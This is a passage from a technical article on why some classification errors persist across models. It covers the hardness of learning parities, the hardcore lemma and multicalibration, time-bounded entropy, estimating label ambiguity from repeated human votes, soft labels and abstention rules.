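Rounding makes the problem worse. *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning* (2020) notes that a computer with fixed precision rounds a small enough gradient to zero, which stops gradient descent.

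These lower bounds assume that errors in the gradient can be as unhelpful as the tolerance allows, so they do not rule out every use of gradients. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that gradient descent can learn parities in polynomial time if it uses small enough batches and carefully designed starting weights. Those weights do not depend on the hidden subset, but the method is very different from how people usually train networks.

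### Thirty examples and some algebra

A method from school algebra solves the same problem easily. Let sᵢ be 1 if position i is in the hidden subset and 0 otherwise. Each example then gives one linear equation in these unknowns, with addition modulo 2 (so that 1 + 1 = 0). Here are three examples with three bits:

| Input | Label | Equation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 110 | 1 | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
| 010 | 0 | s₂ = 0 |
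| 011 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |

The second equation gives s₂ = 0, and the other two then give s₁ = 1 and s₃ = 1. The hidden subset is positions 1 and 3.

Gaussian elimination does this systematically for any number of unknowns. With 20 bits, 30 random examples determine the subset with at least 99.9% probability, and a classifier built from that subset is right on every input. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, note that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of bits d, and the number of steps as d³. Elimination is not subject to the limits on gradient methods because it adds individual examples to one another, whereas a gradient averages over them.

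A little label noise ruins this method. If a tenth of the labels are flipped at random, the Bayes error is 10%, but a single wrong equation usually leads to a wrong subset, which predicts no better than chance. With 20 bits, we can still try all of the roughly one million subsets and keep the one that fits best. With 200 bits, there are far too many subsets to check, and the chance that 200 equations are all correct is less than one in a billion. Nobody knows an algorithm that learns noisy parities in polynomial time, so every feasible method may have 50% error even though the Bayes error is 10%.

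### What intermediate labels change

Parity becomes much easier to learn if the training data include intermediate results. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this with images that each showed one line sloping up or down. Each sample was a group of k images, and its label was the parity of their slopes. One network learned from the final label alone, and another also learned from the slope of each line. The first network learned much more slowly. For larger k, it made no progress in 20,000 training steps, even though the second was trained for only 2,500.

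Kim and Suzuki broke a hidden parity into a tree of steps that each combine two bits. With 64 input bits and a hidden subset of 32, this takes 31 steps, each with at most a few thousand possible pairs, whereas there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible subsets of size 32. Kim and Suzuki trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on 100,000 examples. A model trained only on the final answer stopped improving almost at once, and adding layers didn't help, but a model that also received the correct intermediate results during training solved the task. They also proved that, with these intermediate results and enough examples, a single gradient step is sufficient. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) similarly gives a much better learning bound for the parity of all input bits when the model writes out its steps.

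After training, a network can sometimes do without these steps. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a small example with eight bits, where computing the parity of a hidden subset of four takes three two-bit steps. Training gradually replaces the written steps with blanks, so the network has to do the computation internally. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a hidden parity this way and then answer directly.

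Their most useful experiment here trained an ordinary two-layer network on 25-bit inputs. Each label was the parity of 12 hidden bits, and 10% of the labels were flipped. During training, the network also received 11 hints, which were the parities of the first hidden bit, the first two, and so on up to the first 11. The researchers removed the hints one at a time, then tested the network with none. It learned the parity, while the same kind of network trained without hints did not. Training on a mix of examples with different numbers of hints, in no fixed order, also worked.

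Hints like these are rarely available, because whoever writes them has to know the hidden subset already. A company can use them only where it can record an intermediate event between the inputs and the outcome, such as whether a customer complained before leaving. The resulting networks can also be fragile. On related tasks, Tsilivis and colleagues found that networks that had learned to skip the steps often failed on inputs from a different distribution, even if they were over 95% accurate on the original distribution.

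### Failing to represent a rule and failing to find it

In the experiment with hints, the final network had the same architecture and received the same information at test time as the network that failed. The failed network could therefore have reached a good solution with different weights, but training on the labels alone did not find them. In other cases, no setting of the weights gives a good solution.

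*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares the two situations. The model is given a sequence of n elements from a mathematical group, such as rotations of an object, and must work out the result of applying them in order. The paper uses two groups with 60 elements each, so guessing is right 1.7% of the time.

For the first group, A₅, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't represent the answer for long sequences if it has to respond in one pass, so no choice of weights would do better than guessing. The proof assumes, as complexity theorists generally do, that circuits of fixed depth are weaker than circuits whose depth grows slowly with the input. Consistent with this, accuracy in the experiments collapsed at 16 elements with two layers and at 64 with four, while a network with eight layers was still right 89% of the time at 64. These networks had received the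 correct running result at every position during training, so a lack of intermediate labels did not cause the collapse. Transformers that wrote out each intermediate result were always right, up to the longest sequences tested (128 elements).

For the second group, A₄ × Z₅, a fixed number of layers is enough in principle, but the trained networks reached only 25% accuracy at 128 elements. They had learned the part of the answer that depends only on how often each element appears, and guessed among the four remaining possibilities.

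We could not tell the two kinds of failure apart by error rate alone. Adding layers helps with the first group up to a certain length, and the second needs a different training method. Showing that a model class can represent a rule requires constructing the weights or finding them by another method, as the training with hints did.

### Labels that no feasible method can predict

Gaussian elimination works on parity because parity has a simple algebraic structure. Cryptographers design functions with no such structure to exploit. A pseudorandom function combines an input with a secret key, and nobody without the key can distinguish its outputs from coin flips in a feasible amount of time. Such functions exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but modern cryptography depends on their existence.

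Suppose the label is one output bit of a pseudorandom function with a fixed 128-bit key. The Bayes error is zero, because a short program that contains the key predicts every label. A thousand labelled samples would almost certainly contain enough information to identify the key, since practically no wrong key would match them all. But testing all 2¹²⁸ keys at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

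Something similar can happen in ordinary business data. Companies often assign customers to trials with a hash, a function that turns a customer number into a seemingly random value. Suppose all the models predict "leaves" for 12 customers with similar records. The company offered a discount to six of them, chosen by a hash with a secret key, and those six stayed. If the table includes customer numbers, the inputs and the fixed key determine who got the discount, but no model would discover this rule. Six of the 36 persistent errors come from this trial. Adding a column that records the offer corrects all six and leaves 30.

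### The hardcore lemma

The models in this example were right about six of the 12 customers and wrong about the rest. A 1995 theorem by Russell Impagliazzo shows that something like this happens whenever a whole class of models falls short. Dwork, Lin and colleagues (2023) summarise the theorem in *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* as showing that any function that is hard to compute looks random on some part of its inputs.

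Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, give a precise version. Let g(x) be the correct label of input x, F a class of classifiers, and F′ a larger class whose members combine many classifiers from F. Suppose every classifier in F′ is wrong on at least a fraction δ of all inputs:

P(f(x) ≠ g(x)) ≥ δ for every f in F′

Then there is a set H, containing at least a fraction 2δ of all inputs, on which no classifier in F does noticeably better than guessing:

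P(f(x) = g(x) | x in H) ≤ 1/2 + ε for every f in F

Here ε is a small number we choose in advance, and a smaller ε requires a larger F′. No size above 2δ can be guaranteed, because guessing on a fraction 2δ of the inputs and being right on the rest gives an error rate of exactly δ.

For example, if δ = 0.05, the set H, called a hard core, contains at least 10% of the inputs, or about 100 out of 1,000. If ε = 0.01, no classifier in F classifies more than about 51 of those 100 correctly.

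Each model is right on about half of a hard core, but different models can be right on different halves, so the lemma allows anywhere from 0 to about 50 persistent errors among those 100 samples. If 24 models guessed independently, there would almost certainly be no sample that all of them missed, whereas 24 models that gave the same answers would all miss the same 50 or so. *Statistical Consistency of Finite-dimensional Unregularized Linear Classification* (Telgarsky, 2012) describes a similar set for linear classifiers. A linear classifier can avoid all mistakes outside this set, but every linear classifier either gives no answer at all on the set or is wrong on some part of it, though not necessarily the same part.

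The lemma's condition is also hard to check. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) shows that F′ needs to include combinations of 1/(ε²δ²) classifiers from F, up to a constant factor. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 40,000 classifiers. Finding that 24 trained models all have error rates above 5% doesn't establish that every such combination does.

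### What multicalibration adds

The lemma says that a hard core exists but not which kinds of input it comes from. Multicalibration gives more detail. A predictor that outputs probabilities is calibrated if, among all the cases where it predicts 20%, about 20% have the label 1. It is multicalibrated for a class F if no test in F can find a sizeable subgroup of those cases where the share is clearly different. In symbols, for every test f in F and every predicted value v,

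|E[f(x) × (g(x) − h(x)) | h(x) = v]| ≤ ε

where h(x) is the predicted probability. Multiaccuracy is a weaker condition that requires this only on average over all predicted values. Dwork and colleagues show the difference with a population of two people whose outcomes are both fair coin flips. A predictor that gives one a probability of 0 and the other a probability of 1 has the right average for the population, but both of its predictions are badly wrong.

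Casacuberta and colleagues proved in 2024 that multicalibration divides the inputs into a limited number of groups, defined by the inputs alone. Within each group of reasonable size, F cannot distinguish the labels from flips of a coin with a fixed bias. If a fraction b of a group has the rarer label, at least a fraction 2b of the group forms a hard core. The result holds for any labels, whether or not they are hard to predict.

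We can apply this to the table in the first section, using the values of η as the shares of label 1 in three such groups:

| Samples | Share of label 1 | Rarer label (b) | Size of the hard core |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 16 |
| 150 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 60 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 1,000 | | | 126 |

The total of 126 is twice the 63 errors the Bayes classifier makes. In the second group, for example, the core could consist of the 30 samples with label 0 and 30 randomly chosen samples with label 1. Choosing the core requires knowing the labels, but a new customer can be assigned to one of the three groups without a label.

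The table would be the same if the labels were deterministic and came from a pseudorandom function with these shares. Multicalibration therefore shows where F cannot predict the labels, but not whether a different class could.

### Reversing the shared prediction

Suppose someone finds a simple test that uses only the inputs and picks out a region where the models' shared prediction is usually wrong. Reversing the prediction in that region would then lower the error. If the region R contains a fraction P(R) of all cases and the prediction is wrong for a fraction r of them,

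reduction in the error rate = P(R) × (2r − 1)

For example, if the models predict "stays" for 40 customers in such a region and 30 of them leave, reversing the prediction cuts the errors there from 30 to 10. A model that misclassified 110 of 1,000 customers would then misclassify 90.

A good model should therefore have no large region of this kind. If its error rate is within one percentage point of the lowest that the class can reach, and the class includes the reversed versions of its own classifiers, then P(R) × (2r − 1) is at most 0.01. A region where the prediction is wrong 90% of the time can then contain at most 1.25% of all cases. In a related result, Casacuberta and colleagues (2026) prove that if a predictor is calibrated and multiaccurate for a class, predicting the more likely label does at least as well as the best classifier in the class.

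We should therefore expect the persistent errors of good models to be mixed with similar samples that the models get right. In the running example, the models might predict "stays" for 90 customers with similar records, of whom 60 stay and 30 leave. The 30 who leave are persistent errors, but reversing the prediction for all 90 would produce 60 errors.

We can check for exceptions by training another classifier to predict, from the inputs alone, where the shared prediction is wrong. We should test any region it finds on new data, because with only 30 errors some description will fit them by chance. Cross-validation can also create a false region. Suppose 50 customers have identical inputs and exactly 25 of them leave. If we hold out one customer at a time and predict the more common label among the other 49, we are wrong every time, because removing a customer puts that customer's label in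 the minority. Reversing the prediction would look perfect on these 50 customers but be right only half the time on new ones.

The argument depends on several assumptions, and when one fails, a recognisable region of errors can remain. The test must not use the label, even indirectly. "Customers who left although the models predicted that they would stay" describes errors perfectly but is useless for prediction, because it requires knowing who left. A similar mistake is to look at only one class. A group of birds that a model calls frogs may be easy to distinguish from other birds, but the same region may contain even more real frogs.

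The training method must also come close to minimising the error rate, which is less certain for rare groups. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a regularised linear model misclassifies nearly all members of a subgroup as the subgroup becomes rarer. Another linear model classifies nearly all of them correctly, and training that focuses on the worst-performing subgroup finds that model. The paper also describes a real chest X-ray model that was much worse at detecting a collapsed lung in patients without a chest drain. The drain is a treatment, so the model did worst on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis.

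One method looks for subgroups within each class by clustering the network's internal features, then retrains the network to do well on its worst cluster. This raised accuracy on the worst subgroup by up to 22 percentage points, so the errors it corrected were not irreducible.

Finally, the training and test data must come from the same distribution. Suppose 80% of the customers in a region left during the training period, but only 20% left during the test period, after a price cut. Every good model predicts "leaves" for that region and is wrong about 80% of its test customers. Reversing the prediction would help, but nothing in the training data could have shown this. The vineyard pixels that ten architectures assigned to the wrong crop may be an example, since the test blocks came from different parts of the image than the training data.

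### Randomness relative to computing time

The Bayes error ignores computing time, so it treats parity and pseudorandom labels as perfectly predictable. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose two measures that take computing time into account. They consider all programs that assign probabilities to the possible data and finish within a time limit T, and choose the program P that minimises

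length of P in bits + E[log₂(1/P(data))]

The second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help, which is small if the program predicts well. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity S_T, which measures the structure in the data, and the second is the time-bounded entropy H_T, which measures what remains unpredictable. In classification, the program receives the inputs and predicts only the labels.

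The following table shows roughly what the definitions give for 1,000 labels. The program lengths are invented, and the parities use 100 input bits:

| Source of the labels | Bayes error | Epiplexity (bits) | Time-bounded entropy (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fair coin flips | 50% | 50 | 1,000 |
| A fixed hidden parity | 0% | 200 | 0 |
| The same parity with 10% of labels flipped | 10% | 200 | 469 |
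| A pseudorandom generator with a random 128-bit seed | 0% once the seed is fixed | 50 | nearly 1,000 |

A network trained in the usual way on these labels alone would probably be at chance in all four rows.

The last row follows from a theorem in the paper. The ordinary entropy of these labels is only 128 bits, because the seed determines all of them. But no fast program can exploit this without knowing the seed, so the time-bounded entropy is almost the same as for coin flips and there is almost no structure to learn.

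The parity rows show a limit of the definition, which restricts how long the program may run but not how hard it is to find. The best program contains the hidden subset even if no training method would discover it. Similarly, a pseudorandom generator with one fixed seed would have a time-bounded entropy near zero, because the best program could contain the seed. Finzi and colleagues mention a variant that considers only models that a given training procedure can reach. That variant is closer to what we need for persistent errors. Under it, a long hidden parity would count as random for ordinary networks.

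In practice, they estimate both quantities by training neural networks. A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss, so a loss that falls substantially over a long period indicates a lot of learnable structure. They tested this on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1 and change according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. The models had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps:

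| Rule | What happened during training | Estimated epiplexity | Estimated time-bounded entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | The loss quickly reached its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | The loss did not improve | Low | High |
| 54 | The loss kept improving with more computing | High | Medium |

All three rules are deterministic, so their Bayes error is zero. Simulating 48 steps of rule 30 takes only 3,072 cell updates, so a fast program can predict its output, although Finzi and colleagues describe that output as intractable to predict with limited computation. The high estimate describes what the trained networks could do. A transformer did learn to predict rule 30 when the rule was run for only eight steps.

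"Unpredictable for any model class" can therefore mean two things. If any possible function is allowed, labels are unpredictable only where η lies strictly between 0 and 1, so parities and pseudorandom labels with a fixed key are predictable. If only classifiers that someone could find and run in a feasible amount of time are allowed, pseudorandom labels are unpredictable, but noiseless parities are still predictable because Gaussian elimination solves them. Repeated inputs can help distinguish a fixed rule from a coin flip, because the rule always gives the same input the same label.

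## Measuring ambiguity with repeated labels

Human judgements are the easiest labels to repeat, because we can ask more people. An outcome such as a customer leaving usually happens only once, so ambiguity is much harder to establish.

To test a persistent error, we ask several careful annotators for fresh labels, using the blind procedure from the section on wrong labels:

| Fresh votes | Likely reading |
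| --- | --- |
| Nearly all for another class | Label error |
| Nearly all for the recorded class | The label is right, and the models miss something that people can see |
| Split between classes | Ambiguity, if the annotators were careful |
| Many answers of "cannot tell" | The input lacks the necessary information |

The recorded label should not count as one of the votes. The sample is on the list partly because of that label, so the label isn't a random draw.

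### How many votes are enough

Suppose ten annotators look at a photograph, and six choose "dog" and four choose "fox". If η is the share of all suitable annotators who would say "dog", the natural estimate of η is 0.6. If every value of η was equally plausible before the votes, η now has a 95% probability of lying between 0.31 and 0.83. Ten flips of a fair coin produce a split at least as uneven as 6–4 about 75% of the time, so these votes don't establish that "dog" is the more common answer.

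Six votes out of ten for "dog" are much better evidence that the photograph is ambiguous. If 90% of annotators would say "dog", only about 1% of groups of ten would give "dog" six votes or fewer.

Distinguishing η = 0.6 from 0.5 takes nearly 200 votes at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It takes about 50 votes for 0.7, 20 for 0.8 and 12 for 0.9. Halving the distance from 0.5 roughly quadruples the number of votes.

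We rarely need that much precision to diagnose a failure. The best classifier errs 40% of the time at η = 0.6 and 50% at η = 0.5, so the sample is hard to predict either way. Separating a label error from a coin flip takes fewer votes, because a coin-flip sample gives six identical votes only 3% of the time. But if we tested 30 coin-flip samples, we would expect about one to be unanimous by chance. Collecting a few more votes on each unanimous sample guards against this.

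### Three datasets with many labels per item

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, a set of 511,400 judgements by online workers on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 51 per image. People rarely disagree about sharp photographs of distinct objects, which is partly why the researchers chose CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. Few of CIFAR-10's original labels are wrong, so the extra votes are mainly useful for showing how much people disagree.

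Disagreement is more common in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new votes on each of 3,113 text-statement pairs for the ChaosNLI dataset, described in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. They took the pairs from two existing datasets, SNLI and MNLI, choosing ones on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. Workers had to pass a test before voting, and about one question in ten was a hidden check with a known answer.

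Two of the pairs had the same original split but very different results:

| Text and statement | Original votes | New votes | Reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone glides under a huge parachute at sunrise; the person is falling to safety | 3 "follows", 2 "neither" | 50 "follows", 50 "neither" | Ambiguity |
| A woman on a bench is wearing headphones; she is listening to music | 3 "follows", 2 "neither" | 7 "follows", 93 "neither" | Label error |

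The majority changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. Even 100 votes don't always settle which answer is most common. A separate group of annotators gave another 100 votes on each of 200 pairs per dataset, and their majority matched the first group's on 94% of the SNLI pairs but only 86% of the MNLI pairs.

Nie and colleagues also tested nine language models from that period. Accuracy fell from about 90% on the pairs people agreed on most to about 50% on those they agreed on least, and most of the models' common errors were on pairs people disagreed on. A larger model would have trouble improving on those pairs, because the majority label depends partly on chance.

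Some of the labels in a split vote may be mistakes. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate mistakes from defensible differences by asking annotators to reconsider their own answers. Four annotators labelled 500 of the MNLI pairs and explained each label in a sentence, which produced 1,933 answers. At least a month later, the same annotators judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, without being told who had written it.

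One text reported that Jesuits in Asia made little effort to convert local people, and the statement claimed that their presence had helped to convert them. All four annotators answered "contradicts", and one also answered "follows". In the second round, all four rejected the explanation for "follows", including the person who had written it, although the first-round count of four to one had looked like mild ambiguity.

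| | Different labels per item | Agreement (1 = perfect, 0 = chance) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All answers | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Answers that their own author confirmed | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Answers that most of the other annotators confirmed | 1.28 | 0.69 |

The annotators did not confirm 221 of their own answers, across 188 of the 500 items. Some of the original disagreement was therefore error, but much of it remained after they reconsidered. The peer judgements in the last row removed more, though a majority can also reject an unusual but defensible reading.

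### A score for ambiguity

A dataset with thousands of split votes needs a single number for sorting them. Klugmann and Kondermann (2025), in *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations*, define ambiguity as the probability that an annotator finds the item unsolvable or, otherwise, that a second annotator who can solve it gives a different answer. If q_k is the share of votes for class k and q_cs the share for "can't solve", then

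ambiguity = 1 − (1/(1 − q_cs)) × Σ q_k²

The sum runs over the real classes only, and the score is 1 when everyone answers "can't solve". A modified version rescales the disagreement so that an even split also scores 1:

| Ten votes, two classes | Ambiguity | Modified version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10–0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8–2 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 6–4 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 5–5 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 5–3, and 2 "can't solve" | 0.58 | 0.95 |

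The modified version rises quickly, reaching 0.64 for an 8–2 split even though the majority is clear. With two classes and no "can't solve" votes, the original score is 2η(1 − η), the chance that two annotators disagree. This differs from the best classifier's error rate: at η = 0.6, the score is 0.48, but the best classifier errs 40% of the time.

Klugmann and Kondermann also calculate a range of plausible ambiguity scores for a limited number of votes, using the same reasoning as the interval for η above. For a 6–4 split, the ambiguity is above 0.32 with a probability of about 95%. Ten votes therefore give a fairly good estimate of the ambiguity but leave the majority label in doubt.

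### Why one label per input is not enough

Most datasets have only one label per input. Take the 90 similar customers from the previous section, whom the models can't tell apart. Of these, 60 stayed and 30, the remaining persistent errors, left. At least three accounts fit these outcomes:

| What the 90 customers are like | Expected to leave | Pairs that would differ if each customer had a second, independent outcome |
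| --- | --- | --- |
| Each has a 1/3 chance of leaving | 30 | 40 of 90 |
| 50 have a 20% chance and 40 have a 50% chance | 30 | 36 of 90 |
| 30 are certain to leave and 60 are certain to stay | 30 | 0 of 90 |

With one outcome per customer, we expect 30 leavers in every case. In the first row the uncertainty is all aleatoric, and in the last it is all epistemic, because a model with the right rule would predict every customer correctly. Better calibration wouldn't help tell the cases apart either, because a predicted probability of 1/3 is calibrated in all three.

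To choose between the accounts, we would need an assumption, such as that customers with similar records have similar values of η. This assumption is often reasonable, but it can fail badly, as it does with parity labels.

Two labels per input remove the need for such an assumption. Take a group of inputs that a model cannot distinguish, and let m be the average of η in the group. The chance that two independent labels for the same input differ is 2η(1 − η), and averaging this over the group gives

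variance of η within the group = m(1 − m) − (share of pairs that differ)/2

The left side is the epistemic part. A model that could distinguish the inputs would remove it. The aleatoric part is half the share of pairs that differ. In the second row of the table, m(1 − m) = 0.222 and the aleatoric part is 0.2, so 0.022 is epistemic. In the last row, all 0.222 is epistemic.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for models that predict a distribution over the possible values of η. Such a model is higher-order calibrated if, among all the inputs that receive the same prediction, the true values of η follow the predicted distribution. Its estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty is then correct on average over those inputs, with no assumptions about the data. Two labels per input are enough if we measure uncertainty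 by squared error, as above, and more labels reveal more of the distribution of η.

### Letting a model see the first answer

Two labels per input can also give an estimate for an individual prediction. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a model on pairs of labels and let it "cheat" by seeing one label before it predicts the other. A model that already knows η gains nothing from this, whereas one that lacks information should change its prediction. For a class y, the estimated epistemic variance is

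V(y) = p(y) × (p(y after seeing y) − p(y))

Suppose the model gives heads a probability of 0.5. If the coin is known to be fair, the probability stays at 0.5 after one flip lands heads, and V is zero. If the coin is known to have either two heads or two tails, one flip landing heads raises the probability to 1, so V = 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25.

If the model's predictions for pairs are calibrated, V equals the average squared gap between the model's predicted probability and the true one, so a small V limits how often the two can be far apart. For example, among coins with a predicted probability of 0.5 and V of at most 0.0005, at least 95% have a true probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

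Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H and compared it with an ensemble, which estimates the same gap from the disagreement between eight separately trained networks. They also made the task harder by scrambling the centre of each image and adding classes with more varied labels:

| | Estimated squared gap | Actual squared gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best pair model, ordinary images | 0.054 | 0.052 |
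| Ensemble, ordinary images | 0.014 | 0.053 |
| Best pair model, harder version | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Ensemble, harder version | 0.014 | 0.148 |

The ensemble's estimate stayed the same even though its predictions became much worse. Its networks' predictions agreed with one another but shared the same errors, which is also how persistent errors arise.

More data may not help even when the epistemic part is large. For example, pseudorandom labels with a fixed key have no aleatoric part, but predicting them is still infeasible. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a simpler case where the training data never include the relevant kind of input. No amount of further data from the same source would help, but one sample from elsewhere would resolve the uncertainty.

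The method also requires repeatable labels. Ahdritz and colleagues note that many health outcomes happen only once per patient. The outcome for each of the 90 customers also happens only once.

### Ambiguity as disagreement between models

Some researchers call a case ambiguous when equally accurate models disagree on it, which requires no extra labels. Singh, Keane and Pakrashi (2026) introduce a recent version of this approach, RAD, in *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency*. Their example is a university with ten equally good models for judging applications. All ten accept Mary, but they split five to five on Mike, whose grade average is only 0.01 lower. Mary's result looks safe on its own, but the split on Mike casts doubt on it.

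RAD therefore checks nearby inputs as well:

1. Train a set of similarly accurate models, for example decision trees on different random samples of the training data.
2. Create artificial neighbours of the case by moving it part of the way towards similar training samples.
3. Record every model's prediction for the case and each neighbour.
4. Calculate how far the models agree with one another, and how far each model's prediction stays the same across the neighbours.

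The two agreement scores are useful for deciding which predictions a person should review. Singh and colleagues explain that the scores depend on the models and aren't absolute properties of the data.

Model disagreement and label ambiguity can each occur without the other. If annotators split 6–4 on every photograph of a certain kind, all good models should give the majority answer, so they agree even though the label is ambiguous. Models may also disagree on a rare but clear photograph that people all label the same way. The definition is especially unhelpful for persistent errors in a two-class problem, because all the models give the same wrong answer and can disagree only on the neighbours.

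Experiments with human votes support the distinction. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.24 to 0.55 between model uncertainty and human disagreement on CIFAR-10H and a facial-expression dataset. Accounting for disagreement among eight models improved the match only modestly. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez, 2025) compares human disagreement with several measures of difficulty from 29 models, partly on ChaosNLI. The measures were correlated, but human disagreement did not rise steadily with the models' scores.

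Ambiguity also makes it harder to predict when a model will be wrong. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) studied language models that answer factual questions in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*. One question was what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word. Both "dyslexia" and "anagram" are acceptable answers, so a model may be uncertain which to give even though either would be correct. Across six measures of uncertainty, high uncertainty was a better sign of an error on unambiguous questions than on ambiguous ones.

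The researchers then used information about ambiguity to adjust the error predictions. One method used separate predictors for ambiguous and unambiguous questions. Another used ambiguity to adjust the score used to decide which answers to reject. Both methods could improve error prediction, in some cases by more than 10 points on a measure of how well the scores rank answers for rejection.

Recognising the ambiguous questions was harder. For one model and dataset, the uncertainty measures had an AUC of about 0.54, close to guessing. The model's internal activity gave an AUC of 0.71 to 0.73, which is still a weak basis for deciding that a particular question is ambiguous.

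### Why human disagreement is not the Bayes error

Votes estimate how often annotators would choose each answer. This frequency can differ from the probability of the label given the model's input.

Annotator disagreement overstates the Bayes error when it arises because people miss information in the model's input. Annotators may be given less information than the model. The Salinas farmland image has 204 wavelength bands per pixel, while an ordinary colour picture of it has three. People may also overlook something they are shown. If they had to judge at a glance whether a long string of bits has an odd sum, their answers would split even though the bits determine the label.

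Annotators may also have more information than the model. The ImageNet annotators who traced a snake photograph to Utah could agree on the species, but the pixels alone might fit two species. Their labels would then be unanimous even though the model's input is ambiguous. To avoid both problems, annotators should see exactly what the model receives and have enough time to examine it.

Irreducible error also depends on how the recorded label was chosen. Suppose 60% of annotators would label a photograph "dog". If the recorded label is one annotator's answer, the best classifier is wrong 40% of the time. If it is the majority of five answers, the error falls to about 32%, and with 101 answers it is about 2%. Annotators disagree about the photograph to the same extent in all three cases, but the majority of many votes is much more predictable than a single vote.

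If annotators have different habits, the probability of a given vote also depends on who casts it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed VariErr to separate variation between annotators from variation between items. When annotators judged one another's answers, their strictness varied slightly more than the items did (standard deviations of 1.08 and 0.97 on the statistical model's scale). Whether they rejected their own answers depended almost entirely on the annotator (1.19, compared with 0.05 for items).

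Chew and colleagues conclude that stable differences between people explain the disagreement better than difficult items alone. Their evidence is limited because the study had only four annotators. Items also varied more than annotators (0.74 compared with 0.30) in their analysis of departures from the consensus label. If people do differ consistently, η depends on who votes, and repeated votes from the same few people add little.

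*Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) proposes recording each annotator's confidence and reliability separately from the label they chose. Disagreement between confident, reliable annotators is then stronger evidence of ambiguity than disagreement between people who were guessing.

### Training on the whole vote

Once we have confirmed that a sample is ambiguous, correcting its label to the majority answer discards useful information. We can instead train on a soft label, such as 0.6 for "dog" and 0.4 for "fox". The usual training loss for this sample is

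loss = −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

where p is the model's probability for "dog". It is lowest at p = 0.6, whereas a single label of "dog" would push p towards 1.

Peterson and colleagues trained eight network architectures on CIFAR-10H with soft labels and compared them with the same architectures trained on single labels. Soft labels raised accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on 50,000 other CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on images of related but different objects, such as zebras in place of horses. They also made the networks much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right.

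Collecting fifty votes per image is expensive, so Spilz, Oppel and Munz (2026) simulated the annotators in *Representing and Detecting Label Ambiguity in IMU-Based Exercise Evaluation*. They used 100 copies of a rule for grading physiotherapy exercises, each with slightly different thresholds for quantities such as joint angles. Models trained on the resulting soft labels classified at least as well as models trained on single labels on four datasets, and they identified borderline repetitions more reliably. However, the same simulation determined which repetitions counted as borderline, so the result doesn't show how well the method matches disagreement between real therapists.

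Soft labels reduce errors that come from poor training, but they can't lower the Bayes error. They also don't show how many votes they are based on, since 6–4 and 60–40 splits give the same soft label. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) proposes training on a set of plausible label distributions for each input, which keeps information that can be used to decide between making a prediction and getting help.

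### Giving several answers or none

A classifier can also return a set of classes. Conformal prediction, a common method for this, includes every class whose predicted probability exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold using held-out labelled data so that the set contains the correct class in, say, 95% of new cases on average. In a ten-class problem, an ambiguous photograph might get the answer "dog or fox", which is useful if it rules out the other eight classes.

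With two classes, a set that contains both amounts to no answer. The classifier may as well abstain and leave the case to a person or a more informative test. Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, gives the best cases to decline. If an error costs 1 and declining costs d, the classifier should decline whenever

1 − (probability of the most likely class) > d

In the running example, the chance of an error is 0.01 for 800 customers, 0.2 for 150 and 0.5 for 50:

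| Cost of declining (d) | Customers declined | Expected misses among the rest | Error rate among the rest | Total expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0 | 63 | 6.3% | 63 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 38 | 4.0% | 53 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 8 | 1.0% | 28 |

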